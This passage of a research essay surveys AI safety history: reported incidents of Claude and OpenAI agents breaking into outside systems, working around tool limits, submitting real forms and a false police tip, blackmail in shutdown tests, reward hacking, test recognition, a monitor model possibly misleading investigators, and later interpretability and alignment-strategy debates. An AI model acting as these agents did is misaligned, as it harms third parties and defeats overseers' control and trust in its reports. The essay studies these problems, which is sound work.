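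SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'* describes the fourth case, from January. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally broke the system it was supposed to attack, which made its task impossible. It tried eight times to exit but couldn't. It then found a machine belonging to an outside organisation, assumed it was part of the exercise and broke in. Only 1% of its reasoning mentioned the possibility that the machine belonged to an unrelated party.

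Anthropic blamed the incidents on "biased reasoning" and "recklessness", the latter meaning a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of the task. Security Affairs' *A New Claude's Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm* explains "biased reasoning" as reading the evidence selectively to keep working. But one unreleased model stopped its attack when it identified the target as a real company.

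Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes four groups of milder cases: running commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, getting data that required a fee or an access token, and evading limits on a web-reading tool. Anthropic says the effects were minimal and that it considers the behaviour much less serious than the earlier break-ins. It does not report how often the behaviour occurred.

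According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026), Anthropic attributes most of these cases to "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't finish a task. For example, an unreleased model had to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, or the model closed it by accident, it filled in and submitted the real form.

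The false tip in the headline had a different cause. Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it reached a police page about an unsolved murder. In the tip, it claimed to remember seeing someone who matched the description, though the page described no suspect. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, Anthropic believes the model was producing sample content and wasn't trying to deceive anyone. The police website marked the tip as spam.

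### Persistence, poor instructions and cheating

A sceptic could say that most of these incidents were testing accidents. Anthropic had told Haiku not to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but the instructions "did not rule out form submissions", according to the company's report, quoted in The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. In another test, Haiku was supposed to stop before the final submission but submitted the form several times because it expected one more confirmation page. The models that attacked real companies had false information about where they were. Better instructions and correctly configured tests would probably have prevented many of these cases.

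Clearer instructions wouldn't have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. ExploitGym's instructions made clear that agents could exploit only the specified flaw, and the agents discussed this rule at length while looking for ways around it. o3's behavior in METR's tests is also hard to attribute to unclear wording, since the model could say afterwards that the user wouldn't have wanted what it did.

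Persistence is compatible with reward hacking, because an agent can hack its reward without malice. The cleaning robot that covers its cameras is persistent too. Calling the behaviour persistence helps point to a likely cause in training. Suppose an agent gets 1 point for passing a test and 0 otherwise, and its task is impossible. If it stops and says so, it gets 0. If it tries a forbidden workaround that succeeds 5% of the time, it gets 0.05 on average. Outcome-based training will therefore favour the workaround, however small its chance of success.

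A designer could give an agent a point for correctly reporting that a task is impossible, but would first have to know which tasks are impossible. ExploitGym's designers could only estimate how many of their tasks were. Rewarding every report of impossibility, correct or not, would be worse, because an agent would then score best by calling every task impossible.

### The old problems and the old methods

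Reward hacking is the clearest case of a problem that came back. It returned partly because companies train reasoning models and agents on automatic scores, like the one the boat learned from, and agents have far more ways to influence the score than a chat assistant had.

Side effects returned as well. On 4 July, days before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents made so many requests to an internal service that they caused an outage. Nobody had asked them to do this, and their task did not penalize it. Some agents also ended their own runs by trying risky actions to see what would happen. That resembles unsafe exploration, although in the 2016 paper the term referred mainly to agents that were still learning.

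The evidence on resistance to interruption is much weaker. Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 84% of runs of one of Anthropic's shutdown dilemmas, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer after learning it might be replaced*, but the dilemma was fictional. In the real incidents, by contrast, Opus 4.6 tried to leave its task eight times. On the message board, agents gave up their own chances of success so that others could learn from the result, and one with a large remaining budget agreed to finish early after others urged it to "sacrifice". The older theory predicts that an agent will protect its own chance of earning a reward, and it barely addresses agents that give up theirs for the group.

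Researchers had also developed methods for the older problems. One was the impact penalty, which subtracts points for changing the world more than necessary:

$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\, d(s', b)$$

Here $r(s,a)$ is the ordinary reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$, $s'$ is the resulting state, and $b$ is a baseline, such as the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing. The function $d$ measures the difference between $s'$ and $b$, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose the route through the vase earns a reward of 1.0 and the route around it earns 0.9. If breaking the vase counts as a difference of 1 and $\lambda$ is 0.5, the route through the vase is worth 0.5 after the penalty, so the robot goes around.

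The method requires a description of the whole state and a way to work out the baseline. Both are easy to provide on a grid of a few dozen squares, but nobody can provide either for an agent working on the internet. Users also employ coding agents precisely to change things.

The other method was a proof about interruption. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong showed that some learning algorithms don't learn to avoid an off switch. Q-learning, one of these, values an action by the reward $r$ plus the value of the best action available next:

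$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

Suppose a path leads to a reward of 1, but half the time an operator stops the agent before it gets there. Disabling the off switch first costs 0.1 in reward and prevents this. An algorithm that learns from what happens values the path at 0.5 and disabling the switch first at 0.9, so it disables the switch. Q-learning computes values as if the agent will always be free to take the best next action, so it values the path at 1 and does not disable the switch. These values ignore $\gamma$, the number that reduces the weight of later rewards.

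This result doesn't cover the way companies now train language models. In DeepSeek's recipe, for example, the model learns from the final scores of its own attempts, so an interrupted attempt would score badly. And a trained agent can still resist interruption if its reasoning leads it to.

Neither method is among the measures Anthropic has described. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports a classifier that watches for attempts to probe or escape a test environment, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. The classifier acts as an off switch from outside the agent and does not change the agent's incentives. The company has also cut off live internet access for all internal evaluations and is changing its training. Companies reveal little about their training, so one might be using an impact penalty privately, but the public evidence supports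 a revival of the problem statements but not of the methods.

The problem has also changed. In a gridworld, the agent could not know that the vase mattered, because the rule existed only in the researchers' hidden score. Today's agents can read the rule, and some restate it accurately before breaking it. Designers in 2016 worried about how to express what they wanted in a reward. That is still difficult, but the agents at Hugging Face had a clear statement of what they weren't supposed to do.

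### Limits of incident evidence

Most of these incidents are public because a company chose to reveal them. Anthropic didn't discover the false tip of 18 July until 28 September, and told the Philadelphia police on 7 October. Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue* cites an expert who suspects that leading companies have had other incidents they missed or didn't disclose. METR had already documented dozens more across the major companies and, according to The Decoder, wants all of these companies to log such events systematically.

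Outside investigations help, but the company sets their terms. OpenAI chose the period METR could examine, which left out the agents' use of message boards in training since May and a later breach of OpenAI's systems. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. METR stands by its conclusions but acknowledges that some of its judgement calls reflected a concern about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* criticised OpenAI for demanding restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation.

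Rates are even harder to establish. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts and found four cases of models attacking real systems, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. That is about one in 120 million, but few of those transcripts can have involved a hacking task with an accidental internet connection. When Anthropic recreated the situations, models took severely harmful actions 82% of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 still did so in 31% to 33% of runs. Neither the one in 120 million rate nor the 82% rate measures how often an agent doing ordinary work will attack someone.

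The Hugging Face figures have the same problem. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, the 700 attackers were 3.5% of them. But more than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack joined in. The attackers also influenced one another, so they are closer to a single observation than to 700 independent ones.

Nearly all the incidents happened during tests. Many were cybersecurity tests, where the task is to break into something and companies often switch off the usual safeguards. Small changes to a test can greatly change how a model behaves. *AI in 2025* cites a study in which Claude Opus 4.1 schemed in up to 30% of runs without its tools and in none with them. It also relays nostalgebraist's argument that some tests read like bad fiction and prompt the model to play the villain. This is a fair criticism of the blackmail scenario. It applies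 less well to ExploitGym, where the task was dull and technical and the drama came from the agents' own actions.

The investigators also had far too much text to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of it. Sol tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and in one case it failed to make clear that an agent's behaviour was malicious. The model was also one of the two known to have taken part in the attack, and METR says it can't rule out that Sol misled the investigators.

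## What researchers said when they changed course: the example of interpretability

Readers have to infer from paper counts and case histories why researchers dropped a line of work, but occasionally the researchers explain why. Two of the best-known interpretability teams, at Google DeepMind and Anthropic, announced three changes of direction between March 2025 and December 2026 and gave reasons each time. Some of the reasons concern their methods and others the models.

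### Taking a network apart

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, goes back to a 2021 paper for the field's original aim. In it, Elhage and colleagues compared their work to turning compiled software back into readable source code. They hoped this would explain known safety problems, reveal new ones and perhaps predict the problems of models that nobody had built yet.

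The obvious place to start was the single neuron, but many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network fits in more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to recover these combinations. It takes the activations $x$, the numbers that one layer of the model computes for a token, and rewrites them as a much longer list of features $f$, nearly all of them zero. It then rebuilds the activations from the features:

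$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e) \qquad\qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$$

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Training adjusts the weights $W$ and the offsets $b$ to minimise

$$L = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty that keeps most features at zero. Each column of $W_d$ has length 1, so training can't reduce the penalty just by shrinking the features and enlarging the columns. Researchers then name each feature after reading the texts that activate it.

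The penalty makes the reconstruction less accurate. Suppose an activation consists of 3 units of one feature and 0.2 of another, at right angles to each other, and $\lambda$ is 0.5. An exact copy has no error but a penalty of 1.6. Dropping the weak feature and shrinking the strong one to 2.75 lowers the sum of error and penalty to about 1.48, so training leads to the less accurate version.

The blogger Scott Alexander tells the story of mechanistic interpretability up to 2025 in Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*. Early success on a toy model with 512 neurons brought in tens of millions of dollars. Then different teams got different features from the same model, and a feature that seemed to mean "God" also responded to vaguely awe-inspiring text, or to text with no apparent connection to God.

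### Losing to a simple probe

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a practical test. The task was to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike the ones in the detector's training data. One detector was a linear probe, which is about the simplest tool available. It gives each activation a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

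$$p(\text{harmful}) = \sigma(w \cdot x + b)$$

A linear probe learns its weights from labelled examples. The rival detector used a small number of the sparse autoencoder's features in place of the raw activations. The team had expected it to work better on unfamiliar prompts, because a rule built from a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to rely on chance patterns in the training data, but it did worse. The linear probes took little compute and performed very well, and the team lowered the priority of basic research on sparse autoencoders.

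Another group's *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* similarly describes promising results that disappeared whenever the researchers looked hard for a strong, simpler method to compare with. They admit they "really wanted SAEs to win", which makes their negative result more believable.

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, disputed what the DeepMind test had shown. He argued that even a perfect autoencoder might not produce a classifier that generalises better, so the result was more informative about where interpretability helps than about autoencoders. Another commenter pointed out that the features contain less information than the activations, because the reconstruction is imperfect, so the detector that used the features started at a disadvantage.

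Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the DeepMind post, replied that this test was only one of his reasons for changing his mind. Several other attempts to put autoencoders to practical use had failed, he said, and autoencoders missed some features and were slow to respond to others. The few successes seemed contrived or were limited to finding things nobody had thought to look for. He would have accepted a result slightly below the probe's, but a large gap suggested that the autoencoders had failed to find the right concepts.

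New kinds of model played no part in this. A detector of harmful prompts reads the user's text, so the same test would have made sense on a chat assistant in 2022. For one of its tests, a later study, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used artificial data with known features instead of a language model. Three of four leading designs recovered only 7% to 9% of those features while accounting for about 71% of the variation in the data. Sparse autoencoders therefore disappointed people on the models they were built for, rather than being stranded by a shift to new ones.

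### DeepMind's case for pragmatism

In December 2025 the same Google DeepMind team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* went further, announcing a shift from complete reverse-engineering to problems that matter for making advanced AI go well. It recommended that researchers choose a measurable task that stands in for the real goal, then try the simplest methods first, including prompting and reading the chain of thought.

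Its main example comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved 0% of the time on the company's existing alignment tests, mostly because it had become good at recognising tests. Jack Lindsey's team compared the model's activations on a pair of contrasting prompts and used the difference as a direction for "this is a test". When they subtracted that direction while the model ran, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple subtraction, despite years of work on them. The 8% figure should be treated with some caution, since changing a network's activations can have side effects, and Google DeepMind acknowledges that telling these apart from real test recognition is a core difficulty.

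The team had mixed reasons for changing course. It was disappointed with the progress of ambitious interpretability work, including its own. It had spent much of 2024 reducing autoencoders' reconstruction error without knowing how low the error had to be for the features to be useful. It also wrote that most existing techniques work poorly on the behaviour that now matters, which involves large models, complex environments, agents and long chains of thought.

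Most of the technical obstacles on its list, including superposition, imperfect reconstruction, and self-repair, already affected base models. In self-repair, other parts of a network compensate when a researcher removes one part, so the experiment doesn't show what the removed part did. The new obstacle is that models increasingly depend on sampling, multi-turn conversations, and tool calls.

A circuit diagram of a network describes how it produces one token. A reasoning model that writes 5,000 tokens before answering runs the network 5,000 times, and each run depends on the tokens sampled earlier. An agent also reads the results of its tool calls, which come from outside the network. Even with a complete diagram, a researcher would still have most of the work to do in explaining why an agent deleted a file.

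New models also made other research more attractive, because they showed signs of scheming, reward hacking and awareness of being tested that were interesting to investigate. The team thought its strongest argument for changing course was that the new approach seemed to work, which is a reason to switch even if the old one had been going fairly well.

### Anthropic's turn to near-term safety work

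Anthropic's interpretability team followed a year later. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had mainly pursued a long-term effort to understand networks fully by splitting them into interpretable parts. The team now favours work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with research that describes a model's thinking at other levels of detail.

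Lindsey gives more weight to changes in the models than DeepMind did. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and GPT-6 Astra's reasoning has also become harder to monitor. Safety staff therefore need a way to look inside the network. Investigations of the recent incidents also often depended on what the model was "thinking" when it acted.

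Researchers also changed course partly out of disappointment. They had found it difficult to give a complete account of a model's mechanisms, while translating internal activity into text was working well enough for Anthropic to base some of the monitors it uses on it. The team doesn't yet consider these tools reliable enough to be the main defence.

The new models seem to have made it harder to explain a network's behaviour completely, but more valuable to have partial information about its internal state. Anthropic's team would therefore have had good reason to move from seeking complete explanations to seeking partial information, even if its earlier methods had worked as well as it had hoped.

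### Methods that suit long reasoning

In *Thought Anchors* (2025), Paul Bogdan and colleagues designed a method for reasoning models. They pointed out that standard interpretability methods study a single run of the network, and instead analyzed the model's reasoning sentence by sentence. To measure how much a sentence mattered, they repeatedly had the model write a replacement and continue to a final answer. They then compared the answers that followed replacements with a different meaning to the answers the model reached after the original sentence.

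Suppose 80 of 100 continuations reach the right answer after the original sentence, but only 30 of 100 do after a replacement. The original sentence evidently changed the course of the reasoning. In the experiments, the most influential sentences were generally those in which the model made a plan or dealt with its uncertainty, for example by going back to check something.

Nanda and his DeepMind colleague Arthur Conmy worked on both this paper and the post about sparse autoencoders. This overlap is better evidence of a response to reasoning models than a general remark about long chains of thought. The paper's method could become less useful, though, because it can find important steps only if the model writes them down.

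Natural language autoencoders don't have this limitation. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. The aim is still accurate reconstruction, as in a sparse autoencoder, but a passage of text replaces the list of features. The method wasn't designed specifically for reasoning models. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the autoencoders revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so.

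The training rewards the two copies for rebuilding the activation but doesn't directly reward true descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative anyway, and they checked their findings from the audit with other methods. Relying on an unchecked description is much like relying on a chain of thought.

Anthropic didn't abandon sparse autoencoders either. Its June *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes them as a valuable tool and includes a turn-averaged version, which, judging by the name, summarises a whole turn of a conversation instead of one token.

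### The people who still want a full explanation

*Reverse engineering*, an entry in Arb Research's Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 full-time staff work on the original aim of reverse engineering models, including Chris Olah at Anthropic and Leo Gao. The review lists Lee Sharkey both here and under *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025), so the two camps overlap.

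Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued for continuing because the work is urgent. He wrote that recent advances had made it possible to succeed at interpretability before models become overwhelmingly powerful. He also wrote that people do not understand how their own AI systems work, and called this essentially unprecedented in the history of technology. Anthropic's interpretability team has since prioritized nearer goals over full understanding.

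*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* points out that biologists haven't given up on understanding living things, and argues that neural networks should be much easier to understand because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built. This is a good argument about networks, but it is weaker for agents, which aren't closed systems.

People also disagree about how to choose research. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that it is almost impossible to say in advance how the most important discoveries will be useful, and doubted that Newton or Darwin could have done so. The DeepMind team had written that basic science without clear milestones feels like "fumbling in the dark". The team wanted work to pay off within about ten years and gave extra weight to the next two to five. Even if the two sides agreed about how well reverse-engineering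 was going, they could disagree about whether to fund it, because they disagree about how much time is left.

In late 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, made the most ambitious recent claim, which Zvi Mowshowitz sets out in *I Can See Everything*. Cammarata thinks the field misread its main evidence for superposition. A famous neuron in an image network seemed to respond to both cats and cars, but after looking again for a few seconds, he decided that it detects a V shape. From early checks of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90% of neurons have one main job and another 7% or so have two related jobs, if a neuron's positive and negative activity are counted separately.

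If this holds up, neurons may be readable without an autoencoder, and one of DeepMind's main obstacles is smaller than it looked. Cammarata also believes that larger models learn narrower neurons, which are easier to recognise. If he is right, a change in the models would have revived part of the original programme. He expects understanding the whole network to be easier than finding a single vague concept such as deception, because each explained neuron limits what its neighbours can mean.

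Mowshowitz considers the work important but overstated, and says the rise in readable neurons from 1.7% to 90% is not a like-for-like comparison. testingthewaters adds that the result depends on which texts Goodfire used. An explanation of a neuron should predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does, and the important test is on strange inputs such as jailbreaks, gibberish or patterns the model has never seen. Even if researchers knew what every neuron does, they would still have the problem of following thousands of steps in a row.

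### What 25 experts expected

The announcements come from two companies. Taylor and colleagues at UK AISI gathered a wider range of views for their May 2026 report on oversight, interviewing 25 experts from AI companies, government, non-profits and universities. The report also draws on published research and the team's own analysis, so not everything in it is the experts' opinion.

The report identifies more than twenty ways in which current oversight could get worse and rates the likelihood and severity of each. "Likely" means a 55% to 75% chance of happening before AI fully automates AI research. The report considers interpretability methods, which look inside a network, a promising fallback but not yet mature enough to make up for losses in other forms of oversight. Companies are starting to use linear probes in some products, while more advanced methods remain experimental. The report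 recommends expanding the pragmatic methods and continuing to develop the ambitious ones.

Methods that examine a model's internals could also lose value. In a summary of the report, Taylor recommends measuring whether a model's internal concepts drift during reinforcement learning, since such drift might make it harder to train effective probes afterwards.

The experts in UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* disagreed about questions that would decide which research becomes stranded next. One was whether companies will adopt models that reason entirely in internal numbers, which would remove most of the value of research on reading chains of thought and make methods that examine a model's internals far more important. They also disagreed about whether watching a model's actions will be enough to prevent harm, and whether tests that tempt a model to misbehave give meaningful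 evidence.

Interviews are good for finding out why researchers disagree, but 25 of them can't establish how many researchers hold each view. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) can't either, because it sets out research priorities that its contributors support without recording each contributor's own view of what should come first.

In *Expert Survey* (2025), O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues asked 53 specialists about 105 areas of research on AI reliability and security. With about twice as many areas as respondents, only a few people can have known any one area well. The response rate matters as much as the sample, because researchers who have already left a subject are less likely to answer questions about it. A single survey also can't show that new models changed anyone's priorities, which would require asking the same people the same questions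 before and after the models came out.

### How far to trust the stated reasons

Researchers know things about their own decisions that a count of papers can't reveal, such as which failed experiments discouraged them. But their announcements can leave out a lot, as Nanda's reply to Marks shows. The March post focused on one experiment, although Nanda based his decision on many pieces of evidence. He called the experiment the more "emotionally salient" factor and said his team disagreed about how much weight to give it.

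Hindsight may also have changed the explanation. Long reasoning and tool calls don't appear among the reasons Nanda listed in the spring of 2025, but they are prominent in the December post. Agents had become much more important in those nine months, so the team may have been responding to events. Saying that the models changed is also more comfortable than saying that a method didn't work. DeepMind's account is fairly credible because the team had already published the less comfortable reason, and repeated it in December, when it also admitted "significant tactical errors".

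Lindsey describes priorities that had shifted over the previous year, so dating Anthropic's change to December 2026 would put it too late, and might lead someone to credit it to a model that came out after the work had begun. GPT-6 Astra's low scores, for example, came too late to explain why the team started in this direction, though they can explain why it continued.

The teams have a stake in interpretability. A company's interpretability team has a reason to tell its employer that present-day safety work needs interpretability, though the incidents it cites are real. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* argues for a science that the company hopes to sell. Some of the warmest praise for Cammarata's claim came from OpenAI employees, and according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, OpenAI had been discussing acquiring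 or partnering with Goodfire. Praise from researchers with no connection to either company would be stronger evidence, though the talks don't make the OpenAI employees' praise insincere.

The three announcements are also not independent of one another. Lindsey, Nanda and Conmy all co-wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), and DeepMind's argument for pragmatism relies on an example from Lindsey's team. Their shared conclusion is therefore weaker evidence than it would be from researchers who did not work together or read each other's papers.

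The largest gap is the work people dropped without telling anyone. Even DeepMind's negative results nearly stayed out of public view. The team didn't think they would make a good paper, so it released them as an informal post. In the discussion below Marks's exchange with Nanda, another researcher recalled finding in 2023 that simple probes were excellent classifiers, although they often relied on accidental patterns in the data. That result appeared only as one figure in a paper about something else, just as enthusiasm for sparse autoencoders began.

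## Arguments about which research outlasts a change of model

A team that gives up a long-term project for one that should produce results within 18 months is betting on how long research stays useful. Alignment researchers have argued about that bet since before GPT-3, and the models built since provide some evidence about who was right.

### The case for working with known techniques

In November 2016 Paul Christiano, who later helped develop RLHF at OpenAI, argued that alignment researchers should concentrate on "prosaic" AGI. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system about as capable as a person across most tasks, and it would be "prosaic" if developers built it from existing techniques, such as neural networks and reinforcement learning, without discovering anything fundamentally new about how intelligence works. Some people thought it was pointless to start alignment research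 before knowing what powerful AI would look like, but Christiano replied that researchers might already know if building it required no such discovery.

He gave prosaic AGI a better than 10% chance, and he wanted most of the field to work on aligning it, partly because he expected any other kind of AGI to use many of the same techniques. He also guessed that an hour of alignment work mattered about ten times more if AI arrived within 15 years, which would leave less time for a new idea to appear.

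Christiano put a limit on how much ignorance can cost. Suppose several designs might win, and each needs a completely different approach to alignment. Researchers can still work on the likeliest one. If its probability is $p$, an hour of work now is worth at least a fraction $p$ of an hour done after the winner is known, so knowing the winner speeds up the work by a factor of at most

$$\frac{1}{p}$$

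With $p$ at 25%, that is a factor of 4.

He was right to bet on known techniques, since getting from GPT-3 to today's agents took no new theory of intelligence. But all three changes of model fell within what he called prosaic, and they still stranded research. Researchers still had to guess which known techniques would be used. If a researcher in 2020 had an even chance of guessing each change correctly, $p$ for the whole sequence was 12.5% and the factor was 8.

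Jessica Taylor and colleagues (2016), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, set a stricter standard: solutions should still apply to machine-learning systems far more capable than those of the time. They considered a solution unsatisfactory in the long term if it worked only because the system didn't know some discoverable fact or couldn't think of a particular strategy. Chain-of-thought monitoring would have failed this standard in March 2026, because part of its appeal was that models couldn't control what they wrote there. By September, GPT-6 Astra often could. Monitoring was still useful in the meantime, but interim usefulness isn't part of the standard.

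### Theory that doesn't depend on the model

Alex Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, argues for a very different approach, studying agents in general and proving theorems about them. Altair's example is the theory of computation, where Alan Turing worked out in 1936 what computers can and can't do, and his results hold whatever the machine is made of. If powerful agents obey similarly general laws, theorems about them should survive any change in how companies build models. Altair runs no experiments, because such agents don't exist yet and current models don't show the behaviour that needs explaining.

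One commenter on the post objects that theories can already be tested on two kinds of partly agent-like beings, people and current models, and sees no reason to trust a theory about the first dangerous AI if it applies to neither. The commenter also suspects that the formalisation of computation was a rare success, since many intuitive ideas have resisted neat formalisation. Another commenter replies with a list of ideas that began as thought experiments or mathematics, including relativity and information theory, and adds that most experiments are forgotten too.

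Altair also cites the nuclear physicists, who got the first reactions mostly right on the first try. Commenters argued over this example on *PSA*, a June 2026 post about how few researchers work directly on aligning superintelligent AI. It supports theory less than it seems to, because the physicists also relied on experiments. They knew from theory that a chain reaction grows once each neutron leads, on average, to more than one further neutron, but they couldn't calculate that number from first principles and had to measure it in test piles. Alignment theory might also be most useful for identifying what to measure, but a theorist who sees no use for experiments can't contribute in that way.

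One comment on *PSA* says alignment theory is in a slump because it is hard to see how it applies to language models. According to this commenter, people used to assume that building AGI would require a deep understanding of intelligence, which would help them steer it, but developers got most of the way to AGI with computing power, data and trial and error. This would help explain why agent foundations produced about as many papers in 2025 as in 2020 while the rest of the field grew.

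Christiano, the person most associated with the prosaic approach, disagreed in the same discussion. He pointed to the Alignment Research Center, which is pursuing one of his theoretical ideas and intends to apply the resulting methods to language models. He also defended incremental work on current models, because he expects much of it to carry over to stronger ones.

A theorem remains true when models change, but it may not apply to the new ones. Orseau and Armstrong's 2016 proof about off switches still holds for Q-learning, but it doesn't cover the way companies train language models.

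### Ngo's critique of pragmatic alignment

In *What just happened?*, Richard Ngo (2026) agrees that Christiano predicted the techniques correctly but thinks the research strategy failed. Ngo, who worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, first objects that Christiano considered only two options: aligning prosaic AI, or understanding intelligence well enough to build a safe AI from scratch. This leaves out a third, in which companies build AI without understanding intelligence and researchers use theory to align it. Ngo attributes the omission to treating "build" and "align" as successive steps. The phrase "prosaic AI alignment" added to the confusion because it can mean either aligning prosaic AI or aligning AI by prosaic methods.

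His larger objection is to the strategy's results. Around 2018 its supporters justified RLHF as a first step towards debate and other ways of supervising work that people can't judge. Ngo writes that the next step mostly never came. Instead, RLHF and much of the code for WebGPT went into ChatGPT. WebGPT was a web-browsing model that one of its developers had defended as a way to make models more honest. A researcher from that period described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web". Ngo uses "pragmatic alignment" for the resulting culture, in which almost any argument for building stronger models could pass as safety work.

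If he is right, some alignment researchers helped to create the chat assistant, which then stranded their colleagues' work on base models. How much they contributed is disputed. Christiano thinks ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had only trained it to imitate good dialogues. Ngo answers that contractors preferred the smallest InstructGPT model to a version of GPT-3 more than 100 times its size. But he also relays the researcher Beth Barnes's warning that InstructGPT was probably fitted too closely to its labellers' tastes.

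Sam Marks, who now leads Anthropic's team on supervising difficult work, replied that skipping simple methods is bad science. If researchers had gone straight to debate and got good results, they couldn't have told whether the debate had helped or the human labels alone were enough. Marks accepts that he is following much the same policy as Christiano and should change that policy if it made things worse. He isn't convinced that the policy did, because today's models could easily have been less readable and less useful for safety research.

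Marks also describes a plan under which an alignment method needs to work for only one generation of models. Each generation must not take over, and must be useful enough to help researchers ensure the same of the next. Ngo replies that nobody has a reliable measure of how close a model is to taking over, so the plan would appear to be working until it failed.

So far, events have favored Marks's plan more than many people expected. In 2019 prominent researchers were debating whether AI could ever understand human values, since the leading systems learned by trial and error in simulated worlds. Pretraining on human text largely removed that worry. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026) reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his safety job because he thought current strategies would be enough. Jan Leike of Anthropic told the magazine that the field was still working "on easy mode",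 because models weren't really superhuman yet. Both spoke months before the break-in at Hugging Face.

Ngo prefers research that tries to explain something surprising, which need not be theory. His examples include Owain Evans's work and Anthropic's 2022 paper on calibration. But ChatGPT came out within months of the calibration paper, and post-training soon made the finding much less useful. Research driven by curiosity may be better science without staying useful any longer.

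### Answers that a new paradigm loses

Thomas Kuhn noticed that after a scientific revolution, scientists may be unable to explain something their predecessors had explained successfully. Philosophers call this Kuhn loss. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, Kuhn thought a new paradigm had to keep nearly all of the old one's power to solve quantitative problems, but could lose some qualitative explanations.

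Physicists have sometimes recovered results they lost in a change of theory. *Kuhn Losses Regained* (Midwinter and Janssen, 2012) follows a constant in the formula for how gases respond to an electric field. Classical physics gave 1/3 for almost any model of the molecules. Early quantum theory gave 1.54 in 1921 and 4.57 a few years later, depending on the assumptions. The new quantum mechanics of 1926 restored 1/3. Hardly anyone had treated the change as a loss at the time. Wolfgang Pauli, who found the value of 1.54, reported it matter-of-factly, and good measurements supporting 1/3 came only after the theory had recovered it.

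Among the stranded lines of research, calibration fits this pattern best. Chat assistants lost much of it, although people still wanted to know how confident a model was. Later methods that use a base model recover part of what was lost. The loss was also quantitative, a kind that Kuhn thought a new paradigm could hardly withstand.

Most of the other cases don't fit. Nobody lost an answer when RLHF replaced Askell's 14-conversation prompt, because RLHF did the same job better. Base models took no actions, so there was no earlier explanation of agents' actions to lose.

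The comparison with physics is also limited because AI companies changed the thing being studied, whereas the molecules in those gases were the same in 1912 and 1926 and only the theory had changed. Physicists who recovered the value 1/3 therefore had reason to think classical physics had been right about it all along. The revival of a line of alignment research shows only that the new models resemble what the researchers had assumed.

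### A forecast from April 2023

If researchers could foresee changes of model, they could choose their work accordingly. Seth Herd tried to predict one in *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape* (2023), a quick list of ten reasons written just after hobbyists had used the programs Auto-GPT and BabyAGI to run GPT-4 in a loop. Herd expected such loops to make models dramatically more capable. He predicted that within a year the internet would be full of bots "thinking" up and doing things, and he also expected "incredibly easy interpretability, because these systems think in English".

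The predicted date was too early. A year later the coding agent Devin had only just entered private testing, and agents became common in 2025. After the first reasoning models came out, Herd commented that agents had been delayed because models had needed special training to reason well step by step, agents had struggled to read web pages without vision, and companies had put more effort into improving models than into improving agents.

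Herd was right about the basic design. The Decoder's *Frontier Radar 1* (2026) describes nearly all agents as running the same basic loop. But he underestimated how much the model had to change before the loop worked well.

The claim about interpretability has held up less well. Written reasoning gave monitors information that chat assistants had rarely provided, but that reasoning is often incomplete, and GPT-6 Astra relies on it less.

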